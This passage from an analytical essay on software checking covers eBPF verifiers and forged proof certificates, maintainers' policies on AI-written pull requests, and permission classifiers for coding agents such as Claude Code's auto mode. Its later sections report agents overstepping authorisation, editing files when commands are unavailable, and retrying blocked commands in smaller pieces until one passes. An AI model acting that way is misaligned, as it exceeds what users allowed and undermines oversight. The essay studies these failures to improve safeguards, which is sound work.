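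Refusing a program can also cause harm. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an incident in which the verifier refused valid Cilium programs after a restart, and an entire cluster of servers lost its network connections. This happened because the verifier sometimes analysed branches that could never run. For example, it might have recorded that a value was exactly 15 on a branch that required it to be at most 10. Instead of dropping the branch, the verifier eventually reset the value to "anything", and could then find faults in code that would never run. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised a quick test for such contradictions, which lets the verifier drop these branches. The test slowed the verifier by about 1.5% on average, and Linux has adopted its central function.

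Jia and colleagues prefer to do without the verifier. In their system, Rex, developers write kernel programs in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Rex also stops any program that runs too long. This avoids the verifier's false rejections, but the kernel's safety then depends on the Rust compiler, a much larger program than a proof checker.

A compiler can also automate the workarounds. *DOOM in the kernel, or fibers in eBPF* (ayles, 2026) describes one that rearranges large programs until the ordinary verifier accepts them, which let ayles run the video game *Doom* inside the kernel. This does no harm as long as the verifier is sound.

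### Letting the maker supply the proof

The program with the two reports needs only a line of algebra to show that it is safe. Building an algebra system into the kernel would make the kernel larger and slower, so Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed leaving the algebra to a program outside it. The proposal, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), works as follows:

1. The verifier reaches a requirement that it cannot establish, in this case that the second report ends by byte 800.
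2. It goes back over the instructions that led there and records exact formulas instead of ranges. The end of the report becomes n + (800 − n).
3. It writes down what would have to be true for the program to break the requirement: n is between 0 and 800, and n + (800 − n) is greater than 800.
4. The kernel pauses and passes this condition to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula. The solver finds that there are none and returns a proof.
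5. A checker in the kernel goes through the proof once. If every step follows one of its 50 rules and the proof ends in a contradiction, the requirement holds and the verifier continues.

According to Cai and colleagues, the proof for this program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps deal only with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

The kernel does not have to trust the solver, since a faulty proof should fail the check. This matters because solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, while Sun's checker has about 5,000. Even the largest proofs, up to 8.4 megabytes, took only about three seconds to check. The framework is a form of escalation, because the verifier requires a proof only if its own quick analysis fails.

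With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused. The 512 programs are less varied than that number suggests, because some came from the same source code compiled with different settings, as Sun explained on the kernel mailing list. Even so, if BCF led the kernel to accept the same proportion of the 190 safe programs refused in the earlier example, only about 40 would still be refused. The 50 unsafe programs would then outnumber them, so a refused program would probably be unsafe.

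The general idea is called *proof-carrying code*, after a 1997 paper by George Necula. The maker sends a proof of safety along with the program, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Necula and Peter Lee had written about using it for kernel extensions a year earlier. Nelson, Wang and Torlak suggested it for eBPF in 2021, in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*. Cai and colleagues report that the proofs were very large and the project ended. BCF keeps its proofs smaller by requiring them only for the facts the verifier is missing.

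Sun posted the proposal as a request for comments on 6 November 2025. Alexei Starovoitov, one of eBPF's maintainers, replied that this was "not a review yet" and asked which verifier weaknesses it addressed beyond three Sun had described. He had found that many of the refusals were alike, which may suggest that a few ordinary improvements would fix them. Sun answered with further examples that small changes would not easily fix.

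A year later, Linux had apparently not adopted BCF. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for a talk at a Linux conference in October, describes a kernel that still finds and checks all its own proofs. Fink's group is working on certificates that would cover the whole program, including its loops. The maker would state a fact that holds on every pass through a loop, and the checker would confirm that it holds at the start and that one pass preserves it, instead of following the loop 10,000 times. The group's prototype handles only some eBPF programs.

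### When the checker has bugs

A sound design can be implemented incorrectly. Yu gives an example from 2016, when the verifier in Linux 4.9 first used ranges. The 64 bits that represent −8 also represent a huge positive number, depending on how a program reads them. Yu's example program first compared a value, read as positive, with the largest possible number, a test that every value passes. It then checked that the same value, read as possibly negative, was at most 1. The verifier mixed up the two readings and concluded that the value was 0 or 1. But the value could have been −8, which could have let the program write outside its permitted memory. In 2017, Linux 4.14 fixed this by keeping separate ranges for the two readings.

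Researchers have since proved that the verifier's rules for arithmetic and branches are sound, but the verifier does much more than apply those rules. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody had comprehensively examined the verifier, which changes with every release. In June 2026, 王 reported in *eBPF基金會推動eBPF安全稽核，強化雲端原生底層技術安全* that an outside audit of eBPF had found 14 problems, eight of them high-risk. The 14 included ways to bypass the verifier.

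BCF's much smaller checker had bugs too. Cai and colleagues found 13 while trying to prove it sound. One bug is in a rule that simplifies a comparison between two products. The rule is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but numbers in a computer have a fixed size and wrap around when they get too large. With 8 bits, 64 × 2 comes out as −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is greater than 0. A forger can use the rule to derive a contradiction and then prove anything from it, as with the bug in Lean's kernel. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that the checker accepts as proof of any requirement.

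Sun had tested the checker on genuine proofs from a solver. Such tests can show that a checker accepts good proofs, but testing whether it refuses bad ones requires forged proofs.

How much these bugs matter depends on who submits programs. Jia and colleagues point out that only people with full control of a computer normally load eBPF programs, so they see the verifier as protection against accidents. A forged certificate would let such people do little that they could not do already. But Fink describes the verifier as a security boundary that must handle untrusted programs. In that case, one forged certificate could undo all the protection gained by rejecting safe programs.

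Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement checker, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the unsafe condition is impossible. They used AI tools to help write the code and the proofs. In tests, Keel refused the forgeries and accepted every certificate in the test collection that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 more valid ones. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall inside the kernel. Its guarantee still depends on other software, including the C compiler and the part of the verifier that writes down the condition. If that condition is wrong, a valid certificate for it does not show that the program is safe.

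### Proofs for existing software

Requiring a proof causes fewer false rejections when programmers can easily produce one. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI has since made such proofs easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

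Each proof covers only the property it states. For example, one proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. It holds only for inputs up to a set size and programs that run one task at a time, and it does not show that the programs give correct answers.

A proof may also cover only part of a program, or a modified version of it. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a Lean proof about Binder, the part of Linux that passes messages between programs on Android phones. The theorem covers a remodelled version of the code that unpacks data, but not the rest of a transaction. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to compare the theorem with the code they will run and how they will use it. For instance, a company that runs a proved library on several tasks at once needs another way to catch the errors that arise only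 then, if the proof doesn't cover them.

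## Turning away code that reviewers cannot follow

Most code arrives without a proof, so somebody has to read it, and the break-even rule leaves out the time this takes. Let p be the chance that a change is good, B its value if it is good, and T the time needed to read it, with B and T in hours. A reviewer who refuses a change unread gains and loses nothing. One who reads it and always judges correctly can expect to gain pB − T, so reading is worthwhile only if

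pB > T.

Suppose 1 change in 20 is good, a good change is worth ten hours, and reading each change takes one hour. Reading all 20 would take twenty hours and gain ten, so the reviewer should reject them all without reading them. A few extra facts about a change can reverse this conclusion.

| Change | Chance it is good | Reading time | Expected gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a stranger | 5% | 60 minutes | −30 minutes |
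| From a stranger, at a fifth of the length | 5% | 12 minutes | +18 minutes |
| From a stranger, after honest disclosure | 20% | 60 minutes | +60 minutes |
| From a contributor who is right half the time | 50% | 60 minutes | +240 minutes |

The third row assumes that strangers send 100 changes, of which 5 are good, and truthfully report that 80 are AI output they have not checked. If only 1 of those 80 is good, the reviewer can refuse them all and read the other 20, of which 4 are good.

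A reviewer who cannot fully follow the code gains less from reading it, because reading does not always expose bad work. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, and each bad change approved takes 30 hours to repair. Reading the known contributor's changes and following the verdict then loses an average of one hour per change, instead of gaining four.

Reviewers for Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, ran short of time to read code in the autumn of 2026. The number of open *pull requests*, or proposed changes, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb, a maintainer, used to think that anyone who had learned the project well enough to propose a change deserved a review. But most new pull requests no longer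 showed that effort, and they took much less work to write than to review.

### The rules that projects wrote

Few projects have responded by banning AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 popular software projects on GitHub and found 118 with rules on AI use. Of these, 60 welcome AI-assisted contributions, 32 permit them and 26 discourage or forbid them. Sixty of the 118 require contributors to disclose AI use, and 88 require a person to oversee the work.

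Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied 67 prominent projects with rules on AI-assisted work. They classed 40 as accepting such work on special conditions, 14 as rejecting it, and 13 as applying the same quality standards to all work. They did not test whether the rules work.

Disclosing AI use takes a contributor almost no effort, but it depends on honesty. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Contributors disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of them. The sample leaves out AI-written changes that maintainers liked, so it does not show how often good contributors disclose. If half of them do, disclosure raises the chance that a change is good from 5% to about 16%. A project that rejects every change disclosed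 as AI-written would therefore turn away its more honest contributors and teach the rest not to disclose.

Newcomers to Ghostty, a terminal program, need a maintainer to vouch for them before they submit code. They describe in their own words what they want to change and why, and the maintainer decides. Software closes pull requests from anyone who has not been vouched for. Reading a short description takes a few minutes, so the maintainer can raise p before spending an hour on code. People who repeatedly submit poor work go on a public list, which other projects can use to block them. According to Willison (2026), Mitchell Hashimoto released the vouching system in February 2026 for any project to use, and each project decides whom to trust.

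Other projects limit how much one person can submit. DataFusion allows most contributors three open pull requests at a time, and GitHub (2026) announced a similar setting for all projects on 17 June. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, from GitHub, argues that a cap makes contributors choose their best work. A cap does less against many people who each submit one poor change. The pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had only one. DataFusion's queue was still growing in December, although Lamb credits the cap with showing which changes matter most to contributors.

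On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, limited each person to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on volunteers' time, and that rejected papers count towards the limit. The first objection is strong, since the cap delays a careful, prolific author but not a careless one who submits two papers a year. But counting rejected papers discourages speculative ones, because each rejection uses up half the month's allowance. On GitHub, by contrast, a contributor can submit another change as soon as a maintainer closes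 the last one.

### Closing the door

Some maintainers no longer accept any outside code. The drawing-software company tldraw began closing all outside pull requests in January 2026, although its own staff write code with AI. Tldraw's founder, Ruiz (2026), argues in *Stay away from my trash!* that outside code is probably worth "less than zero" once code is easy to write and bad work looks like good work. The reading rule shows why this could be right. If a maintainer with AI tools can write a change in an hour, receiving it from someone else saves at most an hour, so spending an hour reading it gains nothing, even if the change is certain to be good.

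Ruiz had also caused some of the bad submissions. He used an AI script to turn rough notes into detailed bug reports, some of which described bugs that did not exist. Outsiders gave these reports to their own AI tools, which produced fixes for the imaginary bugs. Nobody had checked whether the reports made sense. Requiring every change to address a reported problem would not have helped, because these fixes already did. Two-thirds of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied also linked to a reported problem.

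The web browser Ladybird stopped accepting patches from outsiders on 5 June. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) acknowledges that outsiders had contributed much valuable code, but notes that an attacker needs only one well-hidden flaw in a browser. A large patch used to take effort, so it was a reasonable sign of good faith, but Kling thinks it no longer is. Ladybird still welcomes outsiders' bug reports and technical advice, which are usually easier to check than patches.

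### Refusing good work because AI wrote it

Bans go further than the closures at tldraw and Ladybird because they reject code for how someone wrote it. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of projects with bans, listed 22 in November 2026, including the browser engine Servo. Collina's virtual file system for Node.js prompted a similar demand. According to Yang and colleagues, more than 80 developers signed a petition to keep AI-generated code out of the project.

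The obvious objection to such a ban is that it refuses good work. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were accepted as often as other changes by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. Acceptance does not prove quality, and the company's AI label may have been applied more often to safer changes. Still, this is evidence that a reviewer who knows who is submitting a change learns little more about it from knowing that AI wrote it.

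One of maintainers' two main replies is that they lack the time to find the good work. The photo-storage project immich, quoted by Hora and Robbes, bans AI-generated pull requests because they tend to need long exchanges with the author. Lack of time justifies refusing strangers' work when few of their changes are good, but it is a poor reason to refuse a contributor with a strong record who submits short changes.

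A ban on AI-generated code can also be defended on legal grounds. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, declines such code because its copyright status is unsettled, and the operating system NetBSD presumes it to be "tainted" unless the core team approves it in advance. Even an expert reviewer may be unable to tell from working code whether a model copied it from someone else. If the legal risk is serious, it is therefore reasonable to ban code based on its origin, even though this means deliberately rejecting technically good work.

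Neither reply fully supports the policy of stb, a collection of small software libraries whose maintainers also refuse bug reports that anyone has analysed with AI. A bug report adds no code to the project, so it hardly raises a copyright concern. Fabricated reports do waste time, but the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, deal with them by requiring a working demonstration of any security flaw. A maintainer can run the demonstration whoever or whatever found the flaw.

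Bans are also hard to enforce accurately. Raskin and colleagues found 117 pull requests where the maintainer's only stated reason was the impression that AI had written them, and 439 with no stated reason. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, but someone whose honest work is closed may leave without protesting. In all, 97.9% of the pull requests were closed without being merged, half of those within about six hours. Maintainers did about 90% of the closing, and bots and contributors did the rest. These figures don't measure how much of the rejected work was good.

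### When the contributor must understand the code

A popular alternative to a ban is to require contributors to understand what they submit. Ghostty calls this its most important rule and says that anyone who cannot explain a change without AI should not submit it. The rule gives reviewers someone who can answer questions and might fix the code later. In October, Lamb (2026) complained in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that review comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. A contributor who only passes messages between a maintainer and an AI adds work, because the maintainer could question the AI directly.

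Insisting on an explanation can also improve the code. Lamb asked one author to read the comments in a change and restate them in the author's own words. After a few rounds, the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

However, understanding code does not guarantee that it is correct. Collina had reviewed his whole virtual file system and still missed the permission problem. Understanding also does not show good intentions, since a saboteur would understand the code too. A contributor's explanation may also be second-hand, because Ghostty lets contributors learn about their code by questioning an AI agent. If the agent is wrong, the contributor may sincerely repeat its mistake to a reviewer who cannot spot it.

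A reviewer can test an explanation without following the code. For example, the reviewer can ask the contributor what the program will do with an empty file or a very long name, then run it to check. Several correct predictions are better evidence than a fluent description, especially if the reviewer chose the cases after the contributor finished the code. But correct predictions cannot rule out a fault that appears only in cases nobody tries.

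The rule offers little help when neither the contributor nor the reviewer can understand the code. Applied strictly, it excludes all such code, even code with a machine-checked proof. That is too strict if the proof covers the main danger and the code is easy to remove. It is more reasonable for code that other parts will depend on for years, because a proof that the code is safe today does not ensure that anyone can adapt it next year. AI may eventually be able to adapt such code, but in December 2026 Lamb knew of no valuable system in everyday use that AI agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

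The contributor can often make the change easier to check instead. One DataFusion pull request began with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests that Lamb found hard to verify. The version he merged had 191 lines and made it clear how the program's behaviour would change.

### Accepting changes unread

The reading rule also works in reverse for trusted contributors. If 19 in 20 of their changes are good and a bad one takes ten hours to repair, reading every change saves at most half an hour of repairs per change on average. If reading a change takes an hour, the reviewer should accept them all unread.

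The company that He and colleagues studied moved in this direction. Its developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though some other methods they used give a smaller effect. Over the same period, the share of changes that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, while human review became rarer. People still approved about half of all changes without writing a comment.

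The share of changes that the company later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. This is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is weaker than it looks for several reasons:

- A steady share of a growing total is a growing number. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all changes rose 1.8-fold.
- Faults take time to appear. If this month's reverts undo older changes, dividing them by this month's larger output makes the rate look too low.
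- Developers often repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place.
- Nobody reverts a fault that nobody has noticed.

Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few very prolific people.

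The xz backdoor is a well-known case of harm that ordinary checking missed. The compression tool xz is part of most Linux systems, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone, in his spare time. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful changes for about two years, while other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions containing a hidden way into servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. Before then, nobody could have detected the problem by counting reverted changes.

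More reading might not have caught the harmful code, which the attacker hid in files that looked like test data and activated with a script that appeared only in the released package. A cap on outside contributions would not have helped either. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious release came from an account the project already trusted. Two years of good changes, though strong evidence of competence, are weak evidence of honesty if a patient attacker would produce the same record.

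Such cases also change the calculation for trusted contributors. If one bad change in a thousand does 100,000 hours of harm, the average harm of a bad change rises from 10 hours to about 110. Checking each change could then prevent up to 5.5 hours of harm on average, so an hour of checking is worthwhile if it can detect that kind of fault. For xz, such a check would have meant comparing the released package with the public code or having a second person build it.

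### A reviewer that developers can ignore

Maintainers who refuse a stranger's code can enforce their decision. An automatic reviewer that only comments on code depends on developers to act, and they may stop reading if most comments are wrong, just as people stop reading an AI agent's permission prompts. OpenAI therefore tuned its reviewer to raise few false alarms, even though it misses more faults as a result. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, judge a comment by

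P(correct) × saving − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A reviewer should comment only if the comment is likely to do more good than harm on average. Suppose a developer takes 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes, through wasted effort and lost trust. If the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worthwhile when it is at least 37.5% likely to be right. If the bug would waste 15 minutes, the threshold is about 86%. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore mention a possible fault only if it is serious.

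A reviewer that finds fewer faults can catch more overall if developers read more of its comments. For example, a reviewer that finds 80% of faults catches only 40% if developers read half its comments, while one that finds 60% catches 54% if they read 90%. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from the company's reviewer. This is a good sign that the comments are useful, though developers may ignore correct comments or act on mistaken ones. The evidence comes from the company that sells the reviewer and doesn't include a trial against a more suspicious version.

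Silence from a reviewer that seldom comments is weak evidence that a change is good. If the reviewer comments on 50% of bad changes and 5% of good ones, a comment multiplies the odds that a change is bad by 10, but silence multiplies the odds that it is good by only 1.9. A more suspicious reviewer that comments on 90% of bad changes and 40% of good ones would be more irritating, but its silence would multiply the odds that a change is good by 6. The quieter reviewer is better for advising people who will still check the code, and the suspicious one is better for deciding which code can skip human review.

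Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Their reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing system use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same faults. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by that system, compared with 53% on human-written code. When the researchers gave the reviewer less compute, its ability to find known faults also fell faster on AI-written code. They interpret the results so far as showing that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but their test of known faults included only those that people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal a fault that the model and its human reviewers had all missed.

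## Blocking the actions of AI agents

AI agents that write code also run commands, for example to test a program, delete old files or publish a new version. A command takes effect at once, long before anyone reviews the finished code, so a checker has to allow or block it before it runs. The agent is the maker, and the checker is either the user or a second AI model. An agent that works for hours can propose thousands of commands.

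The best-documented case is Claude Code, the tool that Collina used for his virtual file system. It originally asked the user by default before changing a file or running most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an option between asking every time and never asking. In auto mode a second model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August. Many of the figures below come from Anthropic, which makes both the agent and the classifier.

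Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode treats three kinds of action differently:

- Actions that only read or search run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions.
- Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

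The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information at greater length and makes the final decision. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier to allow an action.

### When people stop reading the questions

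Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

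The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so part of the fall may reflect differences between people with short and long sessions.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts they refused, so the results don't show whether they had trouble distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones or approved prompts too readily. But people seem to be lenient in ordinary use as well, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

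Approving so many prompts without reading them can even be reasonable. Suppose that 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, that a harmful one loses the user ten hours, and that reading a prompt carefully takes ten seconds and always reveals the harm. Reading then saves an average of 3.6 seconds per prompt, less than the ten seconds it takes. If a filter showed the user only commands with a 2% chance of being harmful, reading each one would save an average of 12 minutes, so the user would have a good reason to read them.

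A policy of asking about everything is therefore less strict in practice than it appears. Many users set up their tools to skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users are more critical when questions are rarer and broader. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although some of those rejections are probably matters of taste.

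People can do better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. They had few prompts to read, and the prompts were in plain language about things they understood.

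Reducing the number of prompts was not enough, however. Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the excess actions, mainly because they approved two-thirds of the ones they were asked about. This comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan added participants to this group later. Some participants may also have wanted the excess actions.

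Anthropic's experiment suggests that a tired user adds little to the classifier. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused six. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users choose their mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work. Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant questions, but notes that in the experiment it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

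### When most blocks are mistakes

Anthropic's engineering post from March gives error rates for an earlier version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own employees. It missed 17% of *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

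Even at these rates, most blocks can be mistakes. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. Only 83 of the roughly 4,083 blocks, about 2%, stop a harmful action.

Those blocks are still worthwhile if the 83 harmful actions would have done more damage than the 4,000 interruptions. Under the break-even rule, this means H/B must be above 48. Anthropic reports that after a false block, the agent usually has to retry only once. If a retry takes a minute, blocking is worthwhile when the average harmful action would be worse than a 48-minute delay. If each false block stopped the agent until its user came back an hour later, the threshold would be a 48-hour delay.

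The table shows how these results depend on the base rate.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Correct blocks per million actions | False blocks per million actions | Share of blocks that are right | Blocking is worthwhile if H/B is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% | 482 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% | 0.48 |

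The base rate of overstepping can depend heavily on how a request is worded. In paired scenarios from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had consented to, but overstepped in 17.1% of otherwise identical scenarios without that statement. These are per-task rates in scenarios designed to test for overstepping, so they do not show how common harmful actions are in ordinary work.

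A high number of blocks is also poor evidence that a classifier is useful, so somebody has to look at what it blocked. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would include a block even if every action were harmless.

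If the classifier used only its fast filter, one of its two stages, it would miss only 6.6% of overeager actions but block 8.5% of ordinary ones. Compared with using both stages in the example with a million actions, it would stop about 10 more harmful actions and about 81,000 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least about 7,800 times as much damage as a false block. If a false block wastes a minute, the harmful action would have to waste about 130 hours. Few mistakes in an ordinary project do that much damage, but deleting a company's main database could.

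### A test with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and got far worse results. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests covering four kinds of task: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The user's aim is clear, but the limits on what the agent may do often are not. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the cluster is also running other jobs with similar names.

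The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised ones (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones (19.8%). An AI model compared each action with fixed lists to judge whether it was authorised, and a person who re-marked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

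Auto mode missed so much partly because it never checked 93 of the actions, which were edits to project files, and 51 of these were unauthorised. The simulated projects kept their lists of jobs and stored objects in ordinary files, and when the usual command was unavailable, the agent edited the list instead. Anthropic exempts such edits from checking because a user can review them later, but later review is less reassuring when the file controls something already running.

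The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the permitted ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The 32% figure is somewhat inflated, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command in several smaller pieces, and each new block counted as another error.

Ji and colleagues do not think their results contradict Anthropic's, because the two sets of cases are so different. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The August experiment used commands that were clearly dangerous. In AmPermBench, cancelling a job is harmful only if it is the wrong job, and the right one often has nearly the same name. The classifier cannot easily tell the two apart, because it doesn't see the results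 of the agent's earlier commands.

Anthropic's own analysis points to the same weakness. In most of the misses its engineers examined in March, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch.

Auto mode is therefore much better at recognising dangerous commands than at working out whose job or file a command may touch. AmPermBench's results are probably a better guide for a team whose agents work on shared systems than for a programmer working alone on a private project. Ji and colleagues tested a single model in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, so the exact rates are probably out of date. They may also change as agents become more capable. *Will it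 become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a report on how well oversight stands up to advances in AI and what could weaken it.

### Seeing what a command does

The text of a command may not reveal what the command will do. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files that the computer can easily rebuild, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which could include the source code. A checker that reads only the command cannot tell which files it will delete, however strict the checker is.

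Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding. It works as follows:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read and what connections it attempted.
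4. An AI model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The AI model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, the model also stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. When the model only predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

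With auto mode, 62.7% of the benchmark's dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Wu and colleagues built the benchmark around the problem that Caper solves, so these results show the method at its best. On a broader set of tasks by other researchers, the rate of harm fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Running the command first is especially useful when the checker is less capable than the agent. In one task, a command that should have updated a database also deleted three of its tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the checker could justify blocking the command without understanding the program. The extra work added about half a second to each allowed command. But a single run does not show what a program will do later, and Caper cannot undo anything that has left the workspace, so it needs the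 network switched off.

### What happens after a block

In auto mode, the agent normally continues working after a block. It is told why the action was blocked and instructed to look for a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. In the database task, the agent responded to Caper's block by making a backup and running only the update. If no safer way exists, the agent can ask the user.

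According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the next prompt restarts auto mode. If no user is present, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with other work.

Without such a limit, the agent could keep trying until something passed. At a miss rate of 17%, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three independent attempts would get through, though repeated verdicts on the same action are probably not independent.

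Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be independent mistakes. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, that would happen about six times in 100 million. More likely, either the agent is persisting with something harmful or the classifier is repeating the same mistake. Anthropic thinks repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as that a certain server belongs to the company. It makes sense to escalate at this point because the user can supply that information. The limit of twenty blocks, by contrast, would be reached through false blocks alone after about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

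However, users are an imperfect second check. In a third group of Yan's study, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. The participants still approved 46% of those seven.

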